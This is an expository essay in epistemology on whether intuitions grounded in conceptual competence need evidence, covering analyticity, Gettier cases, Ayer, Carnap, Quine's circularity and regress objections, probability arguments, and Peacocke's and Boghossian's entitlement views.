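# Analyticity, conceptual competence and whether philosophical intuitions need evidence

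## What it would mean for an intuition to need no evidence

In epistemology, a person has an intuition when a proposition strikes them as true without their having inferred it from anything else. Philosophers appeal to intuitions about general principles and about imagined cases, and they usually count it against a theory if it conflicts with a strong intuition. Some intuitions seem to come just from understanding the concepts involved. Anyone who knows what a square is accepts that all squares have four sides, and someone who asked to see a sample of squares first would seem to have misunderstood the claim. Some philosophers have concluded from examples like this that certain intuitions need no evidence. Others think that intuitions need evidence as much as any other opinion does, or that they are themselves a kind of evidence.

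The verdict on a Gettier case, a story about a justified true belief that seems not to be knowledge, looks similar at first. Many philosophers once held that a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that these conditions are not enough. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket without realizing it. His conclusion is true and he believes it for good reasons, yet he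 does not seem to know it.

A person can make both judgments from an armchair, but the judgments differ in what the person can say when asked why. A square is by definition a four-sided figure, so the person can give the definition as the reason. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), the philosopher Paul Boghossian observes that in the Gettier case a person can explain why Smith's belief is true and justified but not, with any confidence, why it falls short of knowledge. It simply strikes one that Smith does not know. Gettier did give a reason, which is that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, while Smith relied on a count of the coins in Jones's. Later philosophers have proposed rival explanations, such as that Smith reasoned through a false step or that his method could easily have misled him. Boghossian regards all such explanations as conjectures and holds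 that the verdict would keep its force even if every one of them failed. Philosophers also disagree about the exact logical form of the verdict, and researchers have surveyed how widely people share it.

### Basic terms

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, something that a person can believe or doubt and that is true or false. Propositions are made up of concepts. For example, anyone who thinks that all squares have four sides uses the concepts *square*, *side* and *four*. To understand a proposition is to grasp its concepts, and conceptual competence is the ability to use a concept that comes with understanding it. Boghossian requires the kind of mastery that experts have. He contrasts this with a thought experiment by Tyler Burge, in which a man believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh. Boghossian is willing to grant that the man has the concept of arthritis in some sense,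 but not that such partial understanding could explain how anyone knows things without observation.

Evidence for a proposition is whatever makes it more likely to be true, such as a measurement or a witness's report. Justification is a wider notion, since a person has justification for a belief when it is reasonable, from the standpoint of getting at the truth, for that person to hold it. Most justification comes from evidence, but perhaps not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* describes philosophers who think a person can have an entitlement to accept certain propositions, meaning a right to believe or infer something that does not depend on having evidence for it.

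Justification is a priori when it does not rely on experience, beyond the experience a person needs to acquire the concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* contrasts "all bachelors are unmarried", which a person can know without checking any bachelors, with "it is raining outside now". *Analyticity Reconsidered* (Boghossian 1996) separates a weaker sense of a priori justification from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, a belief has a priori justification if its justification does not appeal to empirical evidence. The stronger sense adds that no future empirical evidence could defeat it. A belief might therefore need no empirical evidence and still be refuted by new empirical evidence.

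### Two kinds of analyticity

The idea that some truths depend on concepts alone took its modern form with Immanuel Kant. He called a judgment analytic when its subject concept contains its predicate concept, as he thought *body* contains *extended in space*, and synthetic when it does not, as in "all bodies are heavy". He also thought that some synthetic judgments, including those of arithmetic, are a priori. But containment is a metaphor, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) explains, it fits badly with truths such as "if Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob". Gottlob Frege instead called a sentence analytic if substituting definitions for defined words, or synonyms for synonyms, turns it into a truth of logic. Replacing "square" with "four-sided figure with equal sides and equal angles" turns "all squares have four sides"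 into a sentence of the form "everything that is F and G is F", which logic guarantees whatever F and G are. Many intuitions fail this test, and the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition [Addendum]* counts this against the view that conceptual intuitions are all analytic. The Gettier verdict is a likely example, since there is no agreed definition of knowledge to substitute. Even when a sentence passes, the test assumes without explanation that people know a priori which words are synonyms and which sentences are truths of logic. W. V. O. Quine later attacked the whole distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences.

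Much of the subsequent argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "true by virtue of meaning". In *Postscript*, Boghossian distinguishes two senses. A sentence is metaphysically analytic if its meaning makes it true without any contribution from the facts. It is epistemically analytic if understanding it is enough to justify a person in believing it.

Boghossian accepts the epistemic notion and rejects the metaphysical one. He argues that meaning determines which proposition a sentence expresses, and that the proposition must then be true for the sentence to be true. Snow was already either white or not white before anyone gave a meaning to the words "either snow is white or it isn't". Likewise, "all squares have four sides" is about squares, not the word "square", and facts about squares make it true. Other philosophers, including Gillian Russell, defend metaphysical analyticity. Each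 notion gives a different reason for rejecting a request for evidence. If a sentence's truth did not depend on the facts, there would be no fact for evidence to bear on. If the sentence is merely epistemically analytic, there is a fact, but anyone who understands the sentence is already in a position to believe it.

### What an intuition is

Philosophers have three main accounts of what happens when a proposition strikes someone as true. The simplest says that intuitions are beliefs; David Lewis wrote that they "are simply opinions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the usual objection, which comes from paradoxes, sets of propositions that all seem true although they cannot all be true. Someone who has worked out which proposition is false stops believing it, yet it often still seems true, just as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to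 a person who has measured both and found them equal. A narrower account, from Kirk Ludwig, counts beliefs as intuitions only if they are formed solely from competence with the concepts. On this account, people could not easily tell when they were having an intuition, because they have no direct introspective access to the unconscious causes of their beliefs.

On another account, an intuition is an inclination to believe, which may stop short of belief. Ernest Sosa proposed that the inclination must come merely from understanding the proposition. This account allows for paradoxes, since a person can be inclined to believe something she knows to be false. George Bealer objected that a person can have the disposition to believe without having the intuition. Someone driving in heavy traffic may be disposed to accept an axiom of set theory if anyone raises it, though nothing about sets seems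 true to her at the time. The objection has less force against Timothy Williamson, who speaks of a *conscious* inclination to believe the Gettier verdict and says he finds nothing further when he introspects.

Bealer and Boghossian think there is a further state, which they call an intellectual seeming. In this state a proposition appears true, much as it can visually appear that a cat is sleeping on the bed, but without any sensory quality. Bealer's example is one of de Morgan's laws, such as the law that "not both A and B" amounts to "not A or not B". At first it may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. Boghossian uses a moral case. A person may find it vividly wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, yet hold off judging until she is sure she has overlooked nothing. He argues that her state in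 the meantime is not yet a judgment.

Williamson reports finding no such state as a seeming. Boghossian replies that many conscious states, including ordinary judgments, lack a distinctive feel. This answers the objection but doesn't show that seemings exist. His argument that they do exist is that being inclined to judge something is not usually a good reason to judge it, yet the Gettier verdict was justified well enough to overturn a long-accepted definition of knowledge. This argument depends on rejecting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably leads to truth. Boghossian rejects reliabilism but acknowledges that a reliabilist could use inclinations alone to explain why the verdict was justified.

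The choice between these accounts changes the question about evidence. We can ask what evidence a person has for her belief that a cat is on the bed, but we don't ask what evidence she has for its *looking* to her as if one is there, only whether the look is a good reason for the belief. If intuitions are seemings, it is trivially true that they need no evidence, and the issue is what a belief based on one needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition also distinguishes having an intuition from the proposition that the intuition presents. Having the intuition may be evidence for the proposition, which may in turn be evidence for or against a philosophical theory. So the claim worth arguing about is that a person may justifiably believe what an intuition presents as true without having any evidence for it.

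### The argument in four steps

A competence intuition is one that comes only from understanding the concepts. The argument that such intuitions need no evidence is as follows.

1. Some intuitions are competence intuitions.
2. What a competence intuition presents as true is therefore epistemically analytic.
3. Understanding such a proposition then suffices for justified belief in it.
4. So a demand for further evidence for the proposition is misplaced.

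Step 3 only spells out the definition of epistemic analyticity, so the substantive moves are those from step 1 to step 2 and from step 3 to step 4. The first goes from where an intuition comes from to what justifies a belief, but origins do not in general settle justification. If a concept were defective, understanding it might prompt people to accept a falsehood. The second depends on how one takes the word "further". Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, notes that it is natural to think that justified belief requires evidence and that understanding a proposition never provides evidence for it. A defender of the argument can answer that understanding does provide evidence, or that justification does not require it. Either answer rescues step 3, but only on the second does it follow that an intuition needs no evidence.

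Philosophers have taken four positions on the argument:

- Some hold that analytic statements make no claim for evidence to support. They accept the conclusion in step 4 but not the route to it, since on their view there is no belief about the facts to justify.
- Some hold that understanding a concept entitles a thinker to certain beliefs. They accept all four steps, often on the strength of a constitutive account, on which being disposed to hold the belief is part of understanding it.
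- Some hold that understanding makes intuitions good evidence. They accept steps 1 to 3, and they accept step 4 only in the sense that a person who has the intuition needs no evidence besides it. This goes naturally with a basis account, on which understanding a proposition gives a good ground for believing it, though one could understand it without believing it.
- Some, Williamson above all, hold that understanding gives no special justification. They deny steps 1 and 2. Williamson argues that a person can fully understand any proposition and still reject it, so that there are no understanding–assent links, which are claims that whoever understands a given proposition must accept it or be disposed to.

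### Four questions about evidence

Someone who asks "What is the evidence for that?" may want any of four different things. They may want support, meaning whatever makes the proposition likely to be true, or the basis of a particular person's belief, meaning what that belief actually rests on. They may be asking about origin, that is, what shows that the intuition comes from understanding alone. Or they may be asking about soundness, that is, whether the concept is defective. A concept is defective if its rules of use commit its users to something false or unwarranted.

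Asking for evidence that all squares have four sides seems pointless, because the proposition follows by logic from the definition of a square, and measuring a thousand squares would not make it any likelier. But suppose a boy who knows what squares are believes that they all have four sides only because a friend told him that every shape does. The proposition is as well supported as before, and his belief still rests on a foolish generalization. Epistemologists distinguish here between having justification for a proposition and justifiably believing it. Dismissing the request for evidence therefore does not settle what anyone's belief is based on.

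Now suppose a girl's belief does rest on the proposition's striking her as true. It may strike her that way because she grasps the concept, or because a teacher once made her repeat the sentence until it stuck. An ingrained association can feel much like a conceptual truth. Many people cannot think of Columbus without thinking "the discoverer of America", but nobody supposes that the discovery is part of what his name means. Boghossian makes a related point about constitutive accounts, that a thinker cannot in general tell by introspection which of her dispositions make up her grasp of a concept. The girl may therefore be unable to show where her intuition comes from, but it does not follow that her belief is unjustified. A self-evident proposition is one that an adequate understanding justifies a person in believing. As Bedke points out, she can know such a proposition without knowing that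 it is self-evident, or even having the concept of self-evidence.

Even if her intuition does come from understanding alone, understanding a defective concept could produce an intuition just as readily. Many people find it obvious that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, but this principle leads to a contradiction when applied to the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. One possible explanation is that the ordinary concept of a set is defective. Boghossian holds that it makes no sense to ask whether a concept on which squares always have four sides is the correct concept of a square. But it seems better to answer that it is correct, because the concept applies only to figures that have four sides. Anyone who concludes that a square figure has four sides is inferring something she already needed in order to call it a square. That is a reason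 to trust the concept, even if the girl has never thought of it, but it does not support the boy's belief, which still rests on what his friend told him about shapes.

The Gettier verdict makes all of these questions harder. It does not follow by logic from any agreed definition. A student may accept it because it strikes her as true or because her textbook endorses it, and if it does strike her as true, she may be drawing on her philosophical training as well as her grasp of the concept. Soundness is also harder to settle. Boghossian argues that whenever a moral concept embodies a substantive view of what is right or wrong, one can sensibly ask whether it is the correct concept, and he thinks the point extends to other normative concepts, probably including knowledge. If he is right, understanding alone does not justify the Gettier verdict, however strongly it strikes people as true.

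## The view that analytic statements make no claim for evidence to support

The oldest reason for refusing to give evidence for an analytic statement is that it makes no claim about the world. We can confirm that it is raining by looking out of the window, but someone who says that all squares have four sides has, on this view, only stated or applied a rule for using the word "square", and evidence cannot support a rule. Likewise, nobody needs evidence that bishops in chess move diagonally. We can ask whether players follow that rule, or whether the game would be better without it, but watching games would not show the rule to be true or false.

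### Rules for using words

The English philosopher A. J. Ayer needed this view to defend empiricism in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that experience could always overturn a proposition about the world, yet nothing seemed able to overturn arithmetic or logic. John Stuart Mill had answered that people trust arithmetic because it has worked in an enormous number of instances. Ayer answered instead that arithmetic has no factual content. He called a proposition analytic if it holds just because of how its symbols are defined. One example is "Either some ants are parasitic or none are," which gives no information about ants, so no discovery about them could refute it.

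Ayer's main argument concerns what people do when arithmetic seems to fail. Someone who counts what she took to be five pairs of objects and gets nine will conclude that she miscounted or that an object went missing, not that twice five is sometimes nine. According to Ayer, such principles hold universally "simply because we never allow them to be anything else". But people protect some factual claims in the same way. In 1930, when energy seemed to go missing in one type of radioactive decay, Wolfgang Pauli saved the law of conservation of energy by proposing that an undetected particle carried it off. Few would conclude that the law is a rule for using the word "energy". People may refuse to count anything as refuting a statement because it expresses a rule, or because they have very good reason to trust it.

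Ayer also said that analytic propositions "record our determination to use words in a certain fashion". This sounds like a report about speakers, which would be an empirical claim that could be false. In the introduction he added in 1946, he denied that analytic propositions describe how people use words. He also gave up the idea that they are themselves linguistic rules, since rules are arbitrary and cannot be true. He now said that they are necessary only because they presuppose the rules. This view is more careful, but it is not obvious how a proposition can be true and yet describe no facts.

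Ludwig Wittgenstein put the point differently. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he discussed grammatical propositions, such as "Every rod has a length", which look like descriptions but serve to show how we use a word. Nobody found out that every rod has a length by measuring rods. He suggested that the sentence conveys roughly that we call something "the length of a rod" and nothing "the length of a sphere". He also remarked that a person who uses a word without a justification does not therefore use it without right. He was writing about someone who says that he is in pain without first checking his sensation against any criterion, but the remark applies more widely, since reasons for using words as we do run out somewhere. It does not depend on grammatical propositions being empty, so a philosopher who thinks that "all squares have four sides" does describe squares could still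 accept it. Later philosophers developed the thought into theories of entitlement.

### Choosing a framework

Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle of logical empiricists, asked where a demand for evidence goes wrong. Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, starts from the idea of a linguistic framework, a system of expressions with rules for using them. The framework of numbers includes numerals, the general term "number", variables that stand for numbers, and rules of deduction. Once people have adopted it, they can ask internal questions, such as whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and answer them by logical analysis. "Are there numbers?" is also easy to answer as an internal question, because "five is a number" follows from the rules. Philosophers who argue about whether numbers exist are evidently asking what Carnap calls an external question,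 about the reality of the whole system. He thinks this question has no content except as a practical question about whether to adopt the framework. Adopting a framework is not an assertion, so it can be more or less useful but not true or false.

Ernest Nagel had asked for evidence that there are such things as infinitesimals and propositions. Carnap replied that the demand is correct for internal assertions but misplaced when someone adopts a framework. A person who asserts that there are electrons needs empirical evidence, and one who asserts that there are primes above a million needs a logical proof. So Carnap exempted only the decision to speak in a certain way from justification, not analytic statements. "All squares have four sides" is an internal statement by this test, so it needs a proof, though a very short one.

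Facts can also influence the choice of a framework. Carnap imagines that investigators confirm reports from séances that a ball moved out of a sealed box. It might then seem advisable to describe space with four coordinates instead of three. He insists that the observation would make the new language advisable without being evidence that it is true. W. V. O. Quine saw no sharp line between evidence that a framework is true and reasons for adopting it, and most philosophers came to think that he had refuted Carnap here. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. The dispute matters less for "all squares have four sides", since it is hard to think of an observation that would make it advisable to call a figure without four sides a square.

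### Thomasson and Warren

Amie Thomasson's modal normativism, set out in *Norms and Necessity* (2020), is close to Wittgenstein's idea. It is a theory of what people do when they use words such as "necessarily". Someone who says "necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried" is conveying a rule for the word "bachelor" by using the word, rather than reporting a fact about bachelors in every possible situation. A chess player does much the same by saying "bishops have to move diagonally" without mentioning a rulebook. Thomasson still allows that such statements are true, because she thinks, much as Ayer did, that calling a statement true adds little to asserting it. She also leaves room for evidence. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O. On Thomasson's account, the rule is that "water" applies only to whatever has the same make-up as the stuff we call water, and chemists had to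 discover that this make-up is H₂O.

Jared Warren defends a form of conventionalism about logic, on which conventions explain logical truths. His example of such a truth in *Logical Conventionalism* is that Rudolf Carnap either is or is not a fried egg. The conventions are rules of inference that speakers follow without ever having stated them. As Sider explains in *Warren's Conventionalism*, certain rules fix the meaning of each logical word, and those rules are automatically valid, meaning that nothing more is required for their validity. Any rules that people could follow can fix a meaning. A person who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" therefore needs no evidence that the inference is good, because the rule she follows is part of what gives "and" its meaning. According to Warren, if people followed rules that allowed them to infer anything at all, their sentences would no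 longer mean what they used to mean, so such rules do not refute the theory.

Warren extends the account to arithmetic, whose axioms imply that there are infinitely many numbers. Kant and many others could not see how a convention could bring that about. Warren replies that the words for existence, like "and", mean whatever their rules of inference make them mean. Crispin Wright goes further towards denying that there is any claim to support. As Robinson (2014) reports, Wright argues that we freely stipulate logical laws, and that they have no knowable objective foundation that would let us think of them as genuinely capable of being true.

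### The argument from probability

Probability theory offers what looks like a proof that evidence cannot bear on analytic statements. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H|E) for its probability given evidence E. Whenever P(E) is above 0,

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose that P(H) = 1. Then the probability that H is false is 0, so the probability that E is true while H is false is also 0. It follows that P(H and E) = P(E), so P(H given E), which is P(H and E)/P(E), equals 1. No evidence with a probability above 0 can therefore raise or lower the probability of H. The usual axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and "all squares have four sides" reduces to a logical truth by Frege's test.

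The derivation is correct, but a probability of 1 does not show that a person needs no evidence for a statement. Someone who sees rain through the window and updates in the standard way will then give a probability of 1 to what she has learned. More evidence cannot raise that probability, but she needed to look out of the window to reach it. A defender can answer that analytic statements differ because they have a probability of 1 before any evidence comes in.

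Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but it had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. Since the theorem follows from the axioms of set theory, the statement "if those axioms are true, so is Fermat's Last Theorem" is a truth of logic. Any coherent assignment of probabilities therefore gives that statement a probability of 1, in 1637 and at every date since.

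Nobody was justified in being certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before there was a proof. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to confirm it for every exponent up to four million, which was good evidence but not conclusive. Leonhard Euler had made a similar conjecture, that it always takes at least *n* positive *n*th powers to add up to another *n*th power when *n* is greater than 2. It stood for almost two hundred years, until a computer search in 1966 found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. It was also reasonable for mathematicians to become more confident of Fermat's theorem in the summer of 1993 and less confident when they heard about the gap in Andrew Wiles's proof, although the theorem's probability in the model stayed at 1 the whole time.

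The model describes a thinker who sees every logical consequence at once, which people cannot do. Ayer wrote that a being with an infinitely powerful intellect would have no interest in mathematics, whereas the rest of us have to calculate even to be sure that 91 × 79 = 7189. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed weaker axioms that allow a person to give a theorem a probability below 1 until she has worked it out, so evidence can raise that probability. On the standard axioms, evidence cannot support a truth of logic, since nothing can make it more probable than it already is, but the axioms do not determine what anyone's belief rests on. A mathematician who believed Fermat's theorem in 1990 because of the computer results had very different grounds from one who believed it in 1995 because she had followed the proof, though the theorem's probability had not changed. The statement about squares is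 much simpler, but since both statements have probability 1, it is the shortness of its proof that makes a request for evidence seem silly.

Around 1930, Wittgenstein wrote that Fermat's proposition makes no sense until we can search systematically for a solution to the equation. On that view, before the proof there was nothing definite to be certain or uncertain about. This is hard to accept, because mathematicians already knew that a single counterexample would refute the proposition, as one refuted Euler's conjecture.

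### Quine's charge of circularity

All versions of this view assume that we can tell analytic statements from others. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1953) argued that nobody had explained the difference. He accepted logical truths there, such as "no unmarried man is married", which stay true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". His objection concerned statements such as "no bachelor is married". The second statement passes Frege's test only if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, and Quine asked what makes them synonyms.

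The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes his search for an account of synonymy. Dictionary definitions do not help, because they report synonyms that people already recognize, except when someone introduces a new word as an abbreviation. Perhaps two expressions are synonyms if exchanging them never makes a true sentence false. In a language limited to plain descriptions, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test because they apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning. They fail it if the language also contains "necessarily", since it is not necessary that everything with a heart has a kidney. But we must then understand "necessarily" to use the test, and the empiricists Quine was criticizing explained necessity by analyticity.

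Carnap also proposed defining analyticity in terms of state-descriptions. A state-description assigns true or false to every basic statement in a language, and a statement is analytic if it is true in every state-description. Quine pointed out that this works only if the basic statements are independent of one another. "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" are not independent. A state-description on which both were true would make "no bachelor is married" false, and so not analytic. To exclude that state-description, we would already have to know that the two statements conflict in meaning.

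Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that Quine was asking for too much, because many respectable words can be explained only by using closely related words. We can also teach the distinction by example. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we would not believe him, but we know what would change our minds. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, we would eventually conclude that we do not understand him. Grice and Strawson also argued that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, it must make sense to say that two sentences are synonyms, since they are synonyms when the true answer to that question is the same for both.

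Boghossian develops this last point. If there is a fact about what "cow" means, he argues, there must also be a fact about whether "vache" means the same. A critic might reply that synonyms are possible but never exist. Yet Quine himself grants that people can create synonyms by stipulation, and it would be odd if they could arise in no other way. The critic could also appeal to the theory that a word's meaning depends on everything its users believe. Boghossian thinks this would make synonyms rare rather than impossible, and that Quine's case for the theory relies on the discredited idea that a sentence's meaning is its method of confirmation.

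These replies make it reasonable to go on calling "no bachelor is married" analytic. They help Ayer less, because he used analyticity to explain what necessity is. A circle of terms that can be explained only through one another is a serious problem for that project, though not for someone like Scott Soames, who thinks we can understand necessity without analyticity. Quine separately claimed that people could revise any statement in response to experience.

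### The regress

In an earlier essay, *Truth by Convention* (1936), Quine asked how a convention could make anything true in logic. Suppose we stipulate that all sentences of the form "if P, then P" are true. To conclude that "if grass is green, then grass is green" is true, we have to reason that it has this form and that every sentence of this form is true. That step already uses logic. If its validity is also due to a convention, we need a further inference to apply that convention, and so on without end. We could avoid the inference by stipulating each logical truth separately, but there are infinitely many of them. Colomina-Alminana (2026), in *Alice Ambrose on Logic, A Priori Concepts, and the Epistemology of Convention*, finds versions of the objection in a 1931 article by Ambrose, and some of Quine's arguments in Margaret Macdonald's 1934 dissertation.

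The usual reply is that the conventions are implicit. People follow the rule for "if" as they follow rules of grammar, without first stating it and then deducing what to do. Wittgenstein wrote that he follows a rule blindly, and a person who does that makes no inference, so no regress starts. Quine foresaw this reply and doubted that it explained anything. He asked what we add by calling logic conventional, beyond saying that people accept it firmly, if nobody ever adopted the convention. Topey (2019), in *Linguistic convention and worldly fact*, answers that this worry would also affect other theories of how words get their meaning. Golan, in *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*, objects that conventionalists have not stated the implicit version precisely. They leave open what to say about rules that cannot be derived from a system's basic rules but are admissible,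 meaning that adding them would not allow us to prove any new theorem.

On Warren's theory, rules fix a meaning only if people could use them. A rule for accepting a sentence and a rule for rejecting it cannot work together, since nobody can do both at once. Sider asks how we know which rules people could use. If we learn this from what people are like, then a philosopher who wants to show that the rules of logic are valid will need some evidence, even if ordinary speakers can follow the rules without it.

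### Squares and the word "square"

The most direct objection, which led Boghossian to reject metaphysical analyticity, is that "all squares have four sides" is about squares. He rests it on the truism that a sentence is true if and only if, for some proposition *p*, the sentence means that *p*, and *p*. A convention can supply the meaning, but *p* must also be the case. He borrows an example from Gilbert Harman, who asks why we should not say that "copper is copper" is true partly because of a very general fact, that everything is identical with itself. A conventionalist can reply that we make it the case that *p* by giving the sentence its meaning. Boghossian finds this mysterious. He thinks the empiricists were drawn to the idea because they distrusted necessary connections in nature and hoped to reduce all necessity to decisions about words.

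Some replies concern time and contingency. If conventions make statements true, it can seem that squares had no particular number of sides until someone adopted the convention, and that they could have had five if people had spoken differently. *Eternal Truth by Convention* uses an idea of Wittgenstein's to argue that some conventions can count as timelessly true. A convention does seem able to apply to times before its adoption, as the calendar of 1582 gives dates to days in the year 1000. Warren replies to the worry about contingency that under different conventions the same string of words might have been false, but it would have meant something else.

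Neither reply explains how a convention could make *p* the case, and Topey reports that this objection is largely what turned philosophers against truth by convention. Warren thinks the argument from the truism is invalid, because a sentence and the proposition it expresses may be true in exactly the same circumstances without having the same explanation. It is necessary both that 2 + 2 = 4 and that triangles have three angles, yet what explains one need not explain the other. So conventions could explain why the sentence "snow is white or it isn't" is true even if they do not explain why snow is white or it isn't. Sider objects that conventionalists surely want to explain the fact about snow as well. If they leave it unexplained, we can ask what justifies anyone in believing it.

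A defender can still follow Wittgenstein and deny that the sentence describes anything. Angove (2018), in *Rethinking Analyticity*, defends analytic truths as norms and discusses the standard metre, the metal bar in Paris that once fixed the length of a metre. While it was the standard, measuring the bar could not have shown that it was longer or shorter than a metre. But the comparison only partly supports the conventionalist. People chose the bar as the standard, but it would have had the same length if they hadn't. Likewise, people chose to call certain figures "square", but those figures would have had four sides under any other name.

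Ayer himself came to see less distance between words and facts. As Angove notes, he wrote in 1956 that to study how people use words is also to study "the nature of the facts which they describe". In the same book he examined how people use the verb "know" and concluded, roughly, that a person knows something when it is true and she has the right to be sure of it. Gettier rejected this definition, among others, seven years later. Ayer was as competent a speaker of English as anyone, and if there is a rule for using "know", he followed it every day, yet he described it wrongly and needed an example to see his mistake. So even if a rule needs no evidence, a philosopher's claim about what the rule is may need a good deal.

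## The view that understanding a concept entitles a thinker to certain beliefs

Someone can agree that "all squares have four sides" is about squares and still think that nobody needs evidence for it. On a constitutive account, being disposed to accept the proposition is part of understanding it. Nobody could first grasp it and then look for a reason to believe it, so defenders of the account conclude that anyone who grasps it has a right to believe it. They usually discuss logical words such as "and" and "if", because what understanding requires is easiest to state for those words.

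### What it takes to have the concept *and*

The account starts from conceptual-role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its content from the part it plays in a person's thinking, above all from the inferences she is prepared to make with it. Christopher Peacocke developed a leading version in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). As Ludwig (1994) explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, Peacocke holds that a person has the concept *and* if she finds three kinds of step primitively compelling, and does so because of their form:

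- from A and B taken separately to "A and B"
- from "A and B" to A
- from "A and B" to B

To find a step primitively compelling, a person must find it compelling, but not because she has inferred it from something else. She must also be able to have the concept without treating the step's correctness as depending on anything further. Someone who hears that it is cold and wet, and concludes that it is cold, normally meets these conditions. The word "primitively" also keeps irrelevant knowledge out of the concept. A logician knows many facts about conjunction that nobody needs to know to understand "and".

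Peacocke then explains how these habits of thought determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. It contributes whatever ensures that the three steps never lead from truths to a falsehood. The first step requires "A and B" to be true when A and B are both true. The other two require it to be false whenever A is false or B is false. These requirements cover every case and give the usual truth table for "and".

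Few concepts fit the theory this neatly. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) argues that Peacocke's account is circular and has no sound way of separating the steps that make up a concept from those that depend on factual beliefs. In his later work, which the review *Truly Understood* discusses, Peacocke holds that a concept also has a rule of reference, which determines what it applies to, and he tries to explain the norms for using the concept in terms of that rule.

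Colours are another difficulty for the constitutive account. We know without looking that nothing is red and green all over at the same time. Boghossian points out that a person could have the concept *red* without the concept *green*, so her grasp of *red* cannot include a disposition to accept that red things are not green. The same is true of *green*, and having both concepts seems to be just having each of them. So even if the account is right about logic, it probably does not explain everything people know without observation.

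### Why the right to believe needs its own argument

Even if Peacocke is right about "and", his theory describes what people must be like to have the concept but does not establish that they are right to reason as they do. A defender of the constitutive account therefore needs a bridge principle, a general claim that connects meaning with justification. Boghossian's version is roughly that, for certain propositions, if being disposed to accept the proposition is part of understanding it, then anyone who understands it is entitled to accept it.

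Being disposed to believe something does not by itself entitle a thinker to believe it. A gambler may be strongly disposed to believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely, but that gives him no reason to believe it. Defenders of the view have to explain why a disposition would entitle a thinker to a belief when it is part of having a concept. The view also cannot hold for every concept. People who used the slur "boche" were prepared to infer that someone was cruel from his being German, and learning the slur entitles nobody to that inference.

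Peacocke's own argument for the connection relies on truth. If a concept stands for whatever makes its basic steps truth-preserving, then those steps cannot lead from truths to a falsehood, and he thinks that "this is as good as justification can get". Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, reply that a person might follow a truth-preserving rule without realizing that it preserves truth. To count her as justified, Peacocke would have to accept something like reliabilism. But if reliabilism were true, the rule's reliability would be enough to justify her, whether or not the rule was part of a concept.

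### The implicit-definition template

Boghossian first tried to derive the right to believe from an argument that any competent speaker could give. An implicit definition gives a word its meaning by laying down that certain sentences containing it are true, or that certain inferences with it are valid. Applied to "and", the version of the argument that Ebert (2005) examines in *Transmission of warrant-failure and the notion of epistemic analyticity* is this:

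1. If "and" is to mean what it does, then the step from "A and B" to "A" has to be valid.
2. "And" means what it does.
3. So the step from "A and B" to "A" is valid.

On this view, a speaker knows the first premise because it states how she gave the word its meaning, and the second because she knows what she means by her own words. If she can know both premises without observation, she can know the conclusion without it too.

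Laurence BonJour objected that people must already know the truth that the definition is supposed to teach them. Suppose someone stipulates that "40 @ 8 = 5" is true, to convey that "@" stands for division. Unless we already had reason to believe that 40 divided by 8 is 5, we would have no reason to read the symbol that way. Boghossian (2003), in *Epistemic Analyticity*, replies that philosophers generally accept that people can know what they mean without investigation, whatever gives their words meaning. If a speaker's use of "and" according to its rules gives the word its meaning for her, she can know what she means by it without first establishing that "A and B" implies A. This seems right about words that a person already uses, although BonJour's example is about interpreting a new symbol.

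Ebert first points out that "means what it does" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the word has some descriptive content. The second premise is then trivial, but the first is doubtful, because Frege introduced "extension" through an axiom that gave the word content and yet led to a contradiction. The phrase may instead mean that the word refers as intended. The first premise is then almost trivial, but the second is a substantial claim, and the speaker needs some warrant for it. A warrant, for Ebert, is roughly whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.

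He then argues that the template leaves out a step. Its conclusion is about words, and a person can know that a form of words is valid without understanding it. Someone who reads no Chinese might learn from a friend that both premises are true of some rules written in Chinese. She could conclude that the rules are valid without knowing what they were. So the template needs a fourth line, in which the speaker stops talking about the words "A and B" and infers A from A and B.

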